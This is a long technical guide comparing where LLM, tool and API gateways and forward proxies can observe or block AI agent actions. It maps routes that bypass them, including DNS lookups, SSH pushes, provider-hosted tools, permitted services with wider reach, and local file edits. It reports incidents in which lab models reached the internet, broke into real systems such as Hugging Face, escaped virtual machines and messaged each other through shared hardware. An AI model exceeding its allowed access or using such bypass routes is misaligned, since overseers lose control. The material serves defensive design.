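The sample file's network rules are in `Audit` mode, so the file as printed sets up a restriction but doesn't enforce it. An inattentive reviewer could miss this because the default action is `Deny` and a separate setting, which belongs to the wider content policy around the network rules, is `Blocking`. Imam recommends testing one call that should succeed and one that should fail, which would reveal the mistake.

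Audit mode shows only where the agent went during the test, so an allowlist based on it will omit hosts the agent needs only occasionally, such as a backup service. If nobody reviews the recorded hosts before copying them, the allowlist may also include one the agent should never have contacted.

Even in enforced mode, Foundry permits the connections that the platform needs to run the agent, separately from the customer's rules. The host rules don't inspect what the agent does at an approved destination. The application is still responsible for authentication and for deciding whether to pay an invoice.

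### Pipelock and the location of secrets

Pipelock, an open-source proxy for agents by the developer Joshua Waldrep, separates access to secrets from direct access to the network, since the two together make a leak possible. The agent holds secrets such as API keys but can reach the network only through the proxy, which stores no secrets. The proxy scans all traffic between the agent and the outside, as Help Net Security's *Pipelock* reports.

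Waldrep argues that "most agent-security tools still need the agent to cooperate", because the agent has to call them. An agent misdirected by an attacker can stop calling them. Pipelock avoids this problem only if the agent has no other network route. The proxy can't ensure that by itself, so the operator has to block other routes with container settings or firewall rules.

Pipelock puts each request through 11 layers of checks. Some restrict the destination, for example by blocking listed domains and internal addresses. Others limit the rate of requests and the amount of data the agent may send to each domain. A data-loss layer decodes common encodings, then searches for 48 patterns of keys, account numbers and other credentials. Pipelock also scans responses for text that resembles instructions to a model. If it can't finish a check because a body is too large or a compressed file is unreadable,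 it blocks the request.

Help Net Security gives no detection rates. Pattern matching works well for keys with a fixed format but poorly for confidential prose, such as a paragraph of strategy. A proxy like this also has to intercept TLS to search inside HTTPS, so the agent's secrets pass through it in readable form even though it doesn't store them. The agent needs to send its keys to the services that issued them, so the operator has to allow those uses while blocking the same keys from going elsewhere.

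Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery and hosting network, describes the opposite arrangement in *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026). A proxy keeps the secret and adds it to the agent's requests to a particular host. In Cloudflare's example, code in the sandbox sends an ordinary request to `github.com`, and a short program in the proxy attaches the token. The program can also log, change or cancel the request.

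Claude Code offers a similar feature called masking. A command receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key in the outgoing request. Anthropic notes that the proxy must terminate TLS to do this, and that the setting is experimental. Without TLS termination, the server receives the placeholder and authentication fails, but the key stays private. Unless administrators list the hosts that may receive each key, the proxy inserts it in requests to every allowed domain.

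Keeping keys away from the agent protects against leaks better than scanning for them does, because the agent can't reveal a key it never had. It doesn't stop misuse, because a misdirected agent can still send harmful requests that the proxy will authenticate. It also doesn't suit every protocol. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires a signature calculated from each request and the secret key. Claude Code's proxy can recalculate the signature for ordinary requests but not for streaming uploads, so a program that makes streaming uploads has to hold the key.

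### What a host allowlist can't express

Suppose the allowlist contains `github.com` because the agent needs the company's repositories, which share that host with millions of other people's. A download from the company's account, an upload to it, and an upload to a stranger's account all look to the proxy like a tunnel to `github.com` on port 443. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains like this one can let data leak out. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, published by Formal, which sells access controls, makes the same point about package registries, where users can upload packages as well as download them.

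The client also supplies the host name, and can give a false one. Many sites share the same servers, and Anthropic cautions that a proxy that doesn't inspect TLS may allow a connection based on one site's name when the traffic is meant for another.

With interception, a rule can be more exact. On GitHub's website, the path contains the name of the account that owns a repository, so a proxy could permit only paths that begin with the company's name. But many APIs identify the account by the key rather than the path. Two requests to a model provider can have the same host, path and method but be billed to different customers and leave the text in different accounts. The proxy has to recognise the key to tell them apart, or replace whatever key the agent sent with the company's own.

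HTTP methods don't reliably show whether a request uploads data. A GET request can contain information in its URL, and Git uses POST when it downloads a repository over HTTPS. A read-only rule like Codex's limited mode would therefore let small amounts of data out while breaking an ordinary `git clone`. Limits on data volume can stop an agent from copying out a whole database, but not from sending out an API key, which is only a few dozen characters long.

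GitLab points out that an agent gains the network access of any allowlisted service it takes over. If the allowlist includes an internal build server with unrestricted internet access, an agent that takes over that server can reach any site on the internet through it.

Operators can reduce these problems by allowing hosts that do only one job. For example, a company can run a private copy of a package registry that agents can download from but not upload to, and leave the public registry off the list. Allowing that host then permits roughly what an administrator would expect. This approach takes more work to maintain, and it isn't possible for a service like GitHub if the agent has to use the service itself.

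### Attacks that network rules can and can't stop

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examine web applications in which a language model turns a user's text into database queries, web requests or commands. Many of the attacks are old ones that now pass through a model. The researchers consider network rules useful mainly when an attack needs the server to contact a destination it shouldn't.

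| Attack | What goes wrong | Value of network rules |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | The application fetches an address of the attacker's choice, often an internal one | High |
| XML external entity attack | A document causes the program that reads it to fetch an outside or internal resource | High |
| Command injection | The attacker's text runs as a system command | High for later connections, none for local damage |
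| SQL injection | The attacker's text becomes part of a database query | Low |
| Cross-site scripting | The application shows a page that runs the attacker's code in a user's browser | Low |
| Insecure direct object reference | The application returns a record without checking whether the user may see it | Low |

In the last three rows, the server contacts only its usual database or sends a page to its usual users, so a destination rule does not block the attack. The application has to prevent these attacks, for example by using a read-only database account and checking who owns each record. In the command injection row, a network rule can stop a command from sending files away but not from deleting them, because the rule acts only on connections.

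The researchers also built a concert-ticket assistant with a tool that fetched web addresses without checking them. They tried to make seven models request internal pages, with ten attempts for each type of attack. Five of the models made at least one forbidden request, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 made none. When the researchers put a list of permitted addresses in the prompt, all seven models resisted direct requests. But a malicious instruction in a stored customer review still worked on Llama 3.3 in all ten attempts, compared with six without the list.

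The ten attempts took place in one conversation, so they weren't independent, and the exact counts deserve little weight. The failure with Llama is still consistent with Uppala's results for tools, where rules in the prompt also worked much better on some models than on others. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian based their ratings on an analysis of how each attack works and did not test network rules.

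In their test application, the internal pages were on the same machine as the assistant. A request to such a page never crosses the network, so a forward proxy on another machine wouldn't receive it. Stopping it requires a boundary on the assistant's machine. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux provides one by giving each command its own private version of the local machine's address, which the command can't use to connect directly to other programs on the machine. Anthropic's proxy also refuses an allowed name if it resolves only to a local address, including the one that cloud providers use to give a machine its settings and credentials. It skips that check when it passes the connection to a corporate proxy, because the corporate proxy then looks up the name and has to do the check.

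## Actions that escape all four

A company could correctly configure an LLM gateway, a tool gateway, an API gateway and a forward proxy and still have no control over some of its agents' actions. Part of the agents' work may happen on another company's servers. Some traffic may take a path that none of the four covers, or reach a permitted service that has much wider access than the agent. Other actions, such as editing a file, produce no traffic when they happen.

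### Tools that the model provider runs

The provider's web search (action 11 in the earlier list) goes like this:

1. The harness sends a model request whose tool list includes the provider's search.
2. The model writes a search query.
3. The provider's own machines run the search and give the results to the model, which may search again.
4. The provider returns a single response with the model's answer and some record of the searches.

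The customer's forward proxy carries one encrypted connection to the provider, as it does for any model call. The tool gateway and API gateway receive nothing. The LLM gateway can read the request in step 1 and the response in step 4. The detail in the response varies by provider and tool. It may include the query and the addresses of the pages found, but the provider reports this information itself and doesn't list the network connections its machines opened.

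The search has finished by the time the response reaches the gateway, so the gateway can't block the search as it could an ordinary tool call. If the model included the name of an unannounced product in its query, the search service has already received it. A data-loss rule that examines the response can raise an alert but can't undo the disclosure.

The gateway therefore has to refuse the request that enables the tool. This is fairly easy when hosted tools appear in the same list as the client's own tools, as in Bolin's sample from Codex. The gateway compares each entry with an allowlist and returns an error if it finds a hosted tool that the company hasn't approved.

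A rule that checks only the tool list can miss some features, because a provider may let clients turn them on through another field, a header, or a saved configuration that the request refers to only by its identifier. Alerting engineers to unknown fields, as PayPal's gateway does, doesn't stop the requests. To prevent hosted tools from running, a company would have to refuse requests with such fields until someone has reviewed the fields.

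The gateway could also delete the hosted tool from the list and forward the rest of the request. The agent would keep working without search, but the developer might not find out why its answers got worse, whereas an error is easier to diagnose. If agents need search, the company can give them a search tool that runs in the harness or on an MCP server inside its own network. The LLM gateway can then withhold the call before it runs, and any search that does run leaves through the company's forward proxy.

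A script that calls the provider directly with another key (action 2) bypasses these rules and can enable any hosted tool the account permits. If a provider lets administrators turn off hosted tools for a whole account, that setting is better than a gateway rule because it covers every caller that uses the company's keys.

Hosted code execution works the same way, except that the model writes a program and the provider runs it. The company's network rules don't apply to that program. Before approving the tool, an administrator should find out whether the program can reach the internet, which files it receives and how long the provider keeps them. The provider already has whatever was in the prompt, so the main new risk is that the program could send it elsewhere.

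A provider may also connect to remote MCP servers on the customer's behalf. The client gives the provider a server's address, often with a credential, and the provider's cloud makes the tool calls. A tool gateway between the harness and the company's MCP servers never receives these calls. The company can close this gap in several ways:

- It can give the provider the tool gateway's address instead of the server's, though it then has to make the gateway reachable from the internet.
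- If it owns the MCP server, it can configure the server to reject every caller except the gateway.
- Its LLM gateway can refuse any request that names an MCP server outside an approved list.

If a tool server that the provider calls goes on to use the company's refund API, the API gateway still checks that request.

### Agents that a software vendor runs

Many business applications now include their own agents. Suppose a company uses a vendor's customer-support software, and an agent in it reads each new ticket, looks up the customer and sends a reply. The harness, model connection, tools and customer records are all on the vendor's side. When an employee turns the agent on, a few requests pass through the company's forward proxy. After that, the agent can work for months without any traffic crossing the company's network.

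The company's API gateway sees this agent only if it calls one of the company's own APIs, for example to check an order. The company can then apply the measures it would use for its own agents, such as a separate identity and narrow permissions. For everything else, the company depends on the vendor's controls and logs. A platform can let customers restrict an agent that runs on its machines, as Microsoft Foundry does with its egress policy, but customers have to trust the platform to enforce the rules.

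The company's most effective control is usually the access it grants when it connects the vendor's software to its data. If the agent's access token covers only support tickets, the agent can't read the payroll system, whatever instructions a malicious ticket contains.

### Paths that no intermediary covers

A developer's laptop may send all its web traffic through a forward proxy in the office and none of it at home. Even with the same agent, settings and task, the push over SSH (9) may leave no record at the company when the laptop is at home.

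Name lookups (10) are easier to overlook, because a network with default-deny rules may still permit them, as Podala Narasimha's does. An agent's DNS service normally contacts outside servers about names it doesn't know, so the agent still has an outbound connection through it.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot through DNS lookups that the company had not filtered strictly enough. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers and restricted lookups to approved domains and record types. Most companies could restrict lookups in the same way, since an agent that needs only six hosts has little reason to look up others.

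OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the automatic stop that should have followed did not work, and Diario TI reports that the manual shutdown came about two and a half hours later. The agent still had a working route to the internet during that time. The effectiveness of a control point that can only raise alerts depends on the process for acting on them.

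A path can also exist because someone set up the environment incorrectly. According to OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models from both companies broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests run by an outside partner, Irregular, after a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Both companies had removed some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models had also been told they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise.

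Anthropic found its cases by reading transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did, in a review that began on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that a wider search brought the number of known incidents to four, all in environments built by the same partner. A check that takes much less work would probably have exposed the mistake at the start. Before each run, a script inside the environment tries to contact an outside address, and the run begins only if the attempt fails.

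A similar-looking case at the UK government's AI Security Institute had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given models internet access for a test, and some models from OpenAI and Anthropic took actions on outside services that it had not authorised. OpenAI notes that the instructions didn't explain how the models could and couldn't use that access. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. A control point can detect this kind of change in volume even if it can't read encrypted traffic.

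### The reach of a permitted service

Administrators writing an allowlist usually ask what the agent needs to contact and what data could leave through each entry. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that they should also ask what each permitted service can contact, because an agent may be able to act through that service.

An agent can therefore affect more systems than its allowlist includes. You can find them by starting with the agent and following every connection through which one system can cause another to act. The list below is for an imaginary company with four permitted services.

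| Permitted service | Why the agent needs it | What the service can do in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | To download software | Contact any website, if nothing restricts its own connections |
| Code repository | To submit changes | Start a build that runs the agent's code on another machine |
| Ticket system | To update tickets | Email the update to a customer outside the company |
| Log collector | To record errors | Write to storage and notify an outside alerting service |

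Three of these need no security flaw. An agent that submits code to the repository can cause a build server to run that code as part of the normal process. If the build server has unrestricted internet access, so does the code. The forward proxy's log contains only a permitted connection to the repository. An administrator can find effects like this one by checking each service's documentation for features that run code, fetch addresses or send messages.

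Flaws are harder to plan for because some haven't been discovered yet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet through an internal service that the company provided for controlled downloads of software packages. They then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The service was on the allowlist for a good reason, and a review that considered only its purpose would have approved it.

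GitLab's reasoning doesn't require the administrator to predict the flaw. The administrator assumes that an agent has taken over the service completely and asks what the service could then reach. For a package mirror, that might be the whole internet or only two public registries, depending on what the mirror is able to contact, and the answer is the same whatever the flaw turns out to be.

Taken literally, this argument would rule out nearly every allowlist, because almost any useful service has connections of its own. It also does not account for how likely a takeover is. A small program that returns files from a disk is harder to take over than a large server with user accounts, plug-ins and an administration page. The argument is more useful for ranking allowlist entries, with complex services that have broad access at the top. GitLab extends the argument beyond AI laboratories to build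 machines, hosted sandboxes and tool servers, which also tend to run code behind an allowlist.

The post's Japanese edition gives four recommendations for a package proxy, the service that fetches packages for machines without internet access:

- Block the functions that ordinary clients never use. A build machine needs to download files and has no reason to call the proxy's administration interface.
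- Limit the proxy's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Watch its traffic for anything unusual. Normal use consists of short connections, small downloads and mostly successful requests, so a large upload or a series of requests for packages that don't exist should stand out.
- Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the internet.

The second recommendation limits an agent's reach the most and requires no knowledge of the agent. In effect, it puts another forward proxy or firewall behind the permitted service. The fourth takes more work, because many internal services have weak authentication and get security updates late, on the assumption that only colleagues can connect to them.

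OpenAI adopted a related rule after July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that compromising a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. A company can test its own design against this rule by assuming that each entry on its allowlist, one at a time, has been compromised and checking for a second, independent barrier.

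### Effects that create no traffic

Suppose a coding agent changes one line of the script that backs up a company's database every night. The agent edits a local file, so no intermediary on the network receives the change. That night, a scheduler runs the script under its own account, on a machine where the agent never worked, and the new line deletes the old backups.

The LLM gateway may have a record of the edit, because the model had to propose either the edit or the command that made it. But to flag the edit as a risk, the gateway would need information that another program runs this file with more access than the agent has.

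Any later traffic is also hard to trace to the agent. A script that the agent edited on Monday may contact an outside server on Thursday, when a developer runs it. The forward proxy then logs a request from the developer's machine, with the developer's proxy credential. If the company restricts agents more tightly than people, the proxy may allow the request under the looser rules for people.

Files that other programs run or follow are common on a developer's machine, including build instructions, test settings, commands that run when a terminal opens, and the harness's own configuration, where a new entry can start another local MCP server. An agent can change these files, delete a folder or fill a disk without a network connection.

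These effects have to be controlled on the machine or through the working process around it. File permissions can make sensitive files read-only for the agent, and monitoring on the machine can record changes. A company can also have the agent work in a disposable copy of the project and accept its changes only after someone reviews them. Review works well for a one-line change to a backup script but less well for a 4,000-line change, where a reviewer may skim past the line that matters.

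### OpenAI's offline training environment

OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents by removing live internet access from the training of its frontier (most capable) models, a policy it announced on 23 October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models still need to learn to search, browse and use applications, so the company built what it calls an offline world, a large store of indexed and cached web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents inside it keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments but can communicate only with authorised agents.

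When an agent browses a cached copy of the web, a form it mistakenly submits on a government website doesn't reach any government office. But the agent is allowed to use the cache, and might attack it like any other service. OpenAI's September guidelines for training therefore call for attack tests on every service a model could reach, including the cache, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

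The offline world was already in use when the agent got out through name lookups on 20 September. OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened the environment and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

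During the pause, OpenAI also used its own models for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Diario TI reports that OpenAI gave teams of agents the code and configuration details for isolated copies of its infrastructure and set them goals such as reaching an outside server. The work used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

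After July, OpenAI cut the number of outside connections but kept some to services for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard, citing OpenAI's post, reports that the red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, and that the flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches, tightened its network restrictions and informed the vendors.

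This is the best evidence so far for judging an allowlist by what its entries can reach. Most companies permit the same three kinds of connection, and few administrators think of a metrics service as a way out. The agents had advantages that an ordinary agent lacks, including the source code, a large budget and instructions to break in. "Limited" access may also mean much less than an open connection. Even so, nearly all the services that a security team had chosen to keep failed, which suggests that the average company's list would do no better.

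The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way for agents on separate machines to communicate through shared hardware. Their messages traveled through a processor, not over the network, so none of the four intermediaries could have recorded them.

According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. This does not mean that no route exists. The finding also depends on the monitors working, and in September a monitor worked but the automatic stop did not. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes, and OpenAI acknowledges that more capable models may find weaknesses these tests missed.

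Anthropic took a similar step two weeks earlier, on 9 October. It restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models had bypassed safeguards and taken unauthorised actions on real websites, including some government sites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline, and will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also updated its web-access tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. The new checks blocked every reported case, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result gives little indication of how the checks would handle a new one.

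### The cost of isolation

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would require stationing research teams at sites around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the expense and operational burden.

His objection applies to a stricter arrangement than the one OpenAI chose. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. OpenAI's researchers can therefore keep working remotely. The models could also get out through the connections people use to supervise them, but removing those connections would make supervision harder.

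Even partial isolation is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, including a two-week pause in some training. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Forlini reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the July incident. None of these figures measures the cost of isolation itself, and the last one leaves out staff time and the harm to other companies, so we can't tell from them whether Adler is right.

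The case for offline work is also weaker outside a laboratory. OpenAI points out that its research models may not have finished their safety training and that it tests them under deliberately difficult conditions. A business usually runs a released model and uses it for practical work. An agent that issues refunds, for example, needs a live payment system. The company can restrict the payment account and the size of each refund, but it can't replace the payment system with a cached copy.

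An agent can do some tasks offline with little loss, though. A coding agent that fixes bugs needs documentation, software packages and a test database. A company can keep local copies of all three, let the agent work with no outside connection except the one to its model, and have a separate process submit the finished change for review. Packages and documentation go out of date, so someone has to update the copies. The update process needs internet access and should run on a machine that the agent can't control.

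## One agent session compared across the four

The coding agent's twelve actions from the first section can serve as one session for comparing the four control points. The session is a constructed example, not a measurement, and the comparison makes these assumptions:

- The harness sends its model calls to the LLM gateway.
- The remote MCP server is behind the tool gateway, and the company's own APIs are behind the API gateway.
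- Programs on the developer's machine connect to these three gateways directly, without the forward proxy.
- Every other HTTP client honours the proxy setting, and the proxy doesn't decrypt TLS.
- SSH and name lookups go straight out to the network.

In the table, "readable" means the control point carries the action and can read its contents. "Host name" means it carries the action but sees little more than the destination. A dash means it doesn't carry the action.

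| Action | LLM gateway | Tool gateway | API gateway | Forward proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harness calls the model | Readable | – | – | – |
| 2. Script calls a model with another key | – | – | – | Host name |
| 3. Call to a remote MCP server | – | Readable | – | – |
| 4. Local MCP server edits a file | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Local MCP server calls an outside API | – | – | – | Host name |
| 6. Shell command calls the company's API | – | – | Readable | – |
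| 7. Shell command calls a third party's API | – | – | – | Host name |
| 8. Package download | – | – | – | Host name |
| 9. Push over SSH | – | – | – | – |
| 10. Name lookup | – | – | – | – |
| 11. Provider's web search | – | – | – | – |
| 12. Form submitted in a browser | – | – | – | Host name |

Three actions (1, 3 and 6) are readable, each at a different gateway. Five more (2, 5, 7, 8 and 12) appear only as host names, all at the forward proxy. The remaining four (4, 9, 10 and 11) pass through none of the four control points. No action appears in more than one log, so an investigator with only one of the four logs would find at most five of the twelve actions.

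The proxy can sometimes stop an action by host name alone. The harness reaches its model through the LLM gateway, so the developer's machine has little need to contact a provider directly. The proxy can therefore refuse the script's model call (2) by leaving model providers off its allowlist, though this also disables the small features that Claude Code runs outside the gateway. The host name is less useful for the third-party API (7) and the browser form (12), because a site the agent needs can also accept a harmful request.

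### Actions the LLM gateway sees only as proposals

The LLM gateway also sees descriptions of actions it doesn't carry. If the model itself generates structured tool calls for them, seven of the twelve actions (3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12) appear this way. They include the local file edit (4) and the push over SSH (9), which none of the four carries. In this setup, those two can be stopped only if the LLM gateway withholds the proposed call. The description may be incomplete, though. A `git push` command with no arguments takes its destination from the repository's settings, which the gateway may never have seen.

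The model proposes no separate call for the script's model request (2), the local server's outside request (5) or the name lookup (10), and the provider's search (11) appears only after it has run. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) recorded similar traffic at the web servers receiving it. When a user shared a link in the chat window of any of six AI assistant services, that service's own servers fetched the page. ChatGPT made one request per prompt and Claude made two, and none of these requests would have crossed the user's network.

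### Adding one control at a time

If the forward proxy intercepts TLS, it can read the five actions that previously showed only a host name, which raises the number of readable actions from three to as many as eight. The number is lower if a program rejects the proxy's certificate, because that program then can't connect. Interception makes no difference to the other four actions.

Default-deny routing blocks the push over SSH. In Docker's agent sandboxes, for example, a proxy filters HTTP and HTTPS by domain, and the sandbox blocks other outside connections, including raw TCP and UDP. The same routing rules can send DNS lookups to the company's own resolver, which reads each name and can block the lookup.

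The company can also set the LLM gateway to refuse requests that enable provider-hosted tools, which removes the provider's search from the session. The next table adds these changes one at a time. The fourth column counts actions that the company has blocked or that the resolver now filters.

| Setup | Readable | Host name only | Blocked or filtered | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session as described | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
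| With TLS interception | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| With default-deny routing as well | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| With provider-hosted tools refused as well | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each change affects different actions, so a company could make them in another order and reach the same result. Default-deny routing alone would leave three actions readable and five with a host name, and would reduce the number of uncontrolled actions to two.

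Network controls can't stop the local file edit (4). GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, for example, restricts which domains an agent in a container can reach but leaves it full access to the container's files.

A control on the machine itself can cover the edit. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, where it can check file, process and network operations even if a script or subprocess performs them. An administrator loads the most important rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but can't weaken those rules. In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and a demanding test, compiling the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%.

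ActPlane doesn't examine file contents. It could block the agent from the company's backup script, but if the agent needs to edit that script, ActPlane couldn't distinguish a repair from an edit that adds a line deleting old backups.

### If programs ignore the proxy setting

Five of the twelve actions reach the forward proxy only because the example assumes that every HTTP client uses the proxy variables. Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript, ignores them unless someone turns on support with `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` or a command-line flag. Even then, a program's own code can override the variables.

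Suppose the script (2) and the local MCP server (5) are Node.js programs and nobody has turned the feature on. Without TLS interception, the number of actions with a visible host name falls from five to three, and the number that no control point carries rises from four to six. With interception, the number of readable actions falls from eight to six. If all five programs ignore the proxy, interception adds nothing and only three actions are readable.

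Reading the model call (1) and the remote MCP call (3) also depends on settings, because the harness has to use the gateways' addresses. If those settings are wrong too and nothing on the network forces traffic through the gateways, the call to the company's own API (6) is the only action that any of the four can still read.

Default-deny routing makes these direct connections fail, so the actions move from the "no control" column to the "blocked" column. GitHub's firewall redirects the container's web traffic to a proxy, so it doesn't rely on the setting and programs need no configuration.

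Enforcement also affects how far an investigator can trust an empty log. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that missing records are meaningful only where traffic must pass through the gateway. Elsewhere, an investigator has to treat activity outside the gateway as unknown. So in the session as described, a proxy log with no entry for a third-party API doesn't prove that the agent never called it.

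Like Claude Code's sandbox, a firewall can apply to only some of the agent's programs. GitHub states in its Copilot cloud agent documentation that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. It would cover the shell command's API call (7) and the package download (8) but not the local server's outside request (5). If the agent controlled its browser through an MCP server, the firewall wouldn't cover the form (12) either. When the firewall blocks a request, it reports both the address and the command responsible, which an ordinary forward proxy can't do.

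### How common each action is

The table gives every action one row, but agents don't perform them equally often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 2 million tool calls from real coding sessions. More than 45% were shell commands. Edits and new files made up 16.3%, `git` and GitHub commands 10.5%, and build commands, including package managers, 5.9%. Shell commands mainly for network use, such as `curl` and `ssh`, made up 1.6%, tools from MCP servers that users had installed 1.4%, and web searches and page fetches 0.3%.

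File changes were therefore about twelve times as common as MCP calls. A tool gateway alone would have covered at most 1.4% of these calls, and less if some of the MCP servers were local. *TraceLab* (2026) found a similar pattern for Claude and Codex, with command execution the most common tool, followed by file operations.

These shares don't measure network traffic or risk. A build command counts as one call even if it opens a hundred connections, and many `git` commands use no network. The sessions also came from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% used Claude Code. An organisation whose agents mostly answer support tickets through MCP tools would have a very different distribution.

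### Podala Narasimha's matrix of threats and controls

Podala Narasimha compares controls by threat instead of by action. The matrix lists ten threats alongside seven technical layers and a governance layer, and marks each layer's protection as primary or supporting.

| Threat | Primary protection | Supporting protection |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads changes its goal | Authorisation, tool boundary, data, governance | Identity, network, runtime |
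| Misuse of a legitimate tool | Authorisation, tool boundary, governance | Runtime |
| Agent exceeds the user's authority | Identity, authorisation | Tool boundary, runtime |
| Malicious or altered tools | Tool boundary | Authorisation, isolation, network, runtime, governance |
| Untrusted code runs or escapes its sandbox | Isolation, runtime | Identity, network |
| Data or credentials leak | Network, data | Identity, tool boundary, runtime |
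| Poisoned long-term memory | Data | Identity, isolation, tool boundary, governance |
| Runaway actions | Tool boundary, runtime, governance | Authorisation |
| One agent impersonates another | Tool boundary | Network |
| Nobody can trace an action to its source | Identity, tool boundary, governance | Runtime |

At the tool boundary, a gateway checks tool calls and, optionally, model calls. Authorisation covers Kubernetes permissions and the API server's admission rules. Runtime covers monitoring and enforcement on the machine. Governance includes human approval and spending limits.

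In the matrix, the tool boundary provides primary protection against six of the ten threats, and the network against only one. In the coding session, though, the tool gateway carries one action and the forward proxy carries five, mainly because the environments differ. Podala Narasimha's agent has almost no route out except through the gateway, so most of its actions have to be tool calls, while the developer's agent has a shell and can act in many other ways. The matrix is consistent with this, since it gives the tool boundary no role against untrusted code.

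The marks in the matrix are the author's assessment, not measurements, and a mark doesn't mean that a layer closes every path. For example, the network is marked as a primary protection against leaks, but the paper's sample network policy allows DNS lookups of any name.

The paper also argues that an instruction in a log line to scale a service to zero would have to get past three independent enforcement points. Nobody has tested that independence. Podala Narasimha proposes testing it by disabling the layers above each enforcement point and checking that the point still blocks the harmful result on its own. Another proposed experiment would run legitimate tasks and attacks with no controls, with prompt instructions only, with each layer alone and with all layers together. It would count completed tasks as well as successful attacks, because a control that blocks everything would get a perfect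 score if only attacks were counted.

### What a measured comparison would need

A control point's log doesn't record actions that bypass it, so comparing controls by measurement requires an independent record of what the agent did. Toyoda and colleagues got one from a sensor in the operating system's kernel. They had an agent harness replay the same 15 actions under different controls, without a live model, then compared each control's decisions with the sensor's record. They started each run only after the control had refused a test action that the policy prohibited, so that they wouldn't mistake a control that wasn't ready for one that the agent had bypassed.

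Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. Together, the harness's own permission controls and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. It missed a message sent over UDP, which default-deny routing blocked in a separate run. On these figures, the three kinds of control together would have covered all 15 actions, but the researchers did not test that combination.

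The 15 actions represent only four of the paper's 15 paths. "Checked" means that a control evaluated the action, whether or not it made the right decision. ActPlane's result is a reason to test the local file edit (4), because that edit happens inside a tool call to a local server. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

Two other studies cover parts of a full comparison. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tests a guard that checks proposed calls and a sandbox that restricts them as they run. A separate observer records the effects. In that system, the harness can send an approved request itself if the sandbox has no route out. The same action can therefore take different routes depending on the settings, so a comparison has to record effects as well as routes. *GatewayBench* (2026) tests MCP gateways on both harmless and malicious tasks, with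 up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added, but its results would cover only the tool gateway.

The list of paths also needs checking. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, withdrew an earlier claim that the system controlled all 123 paths. The system controlled 43 of the 59 paths found by a rebuilt test.

A company could measure the twelve-action session by replaying it on a test machine with a kernel sensor, which would record the file edit and the outgoing connections. The sensor can't observe the provider's search because it runs on the provider's computers. For that action, the company could set up a test website, ask the model to fetch a page from it, and look for the provider's request in the site's log. It could match each recorded effect with the logs of the four control points, then repeat the session without the proxy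 settings.

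## Forcing traffic through the control points, and what it costs

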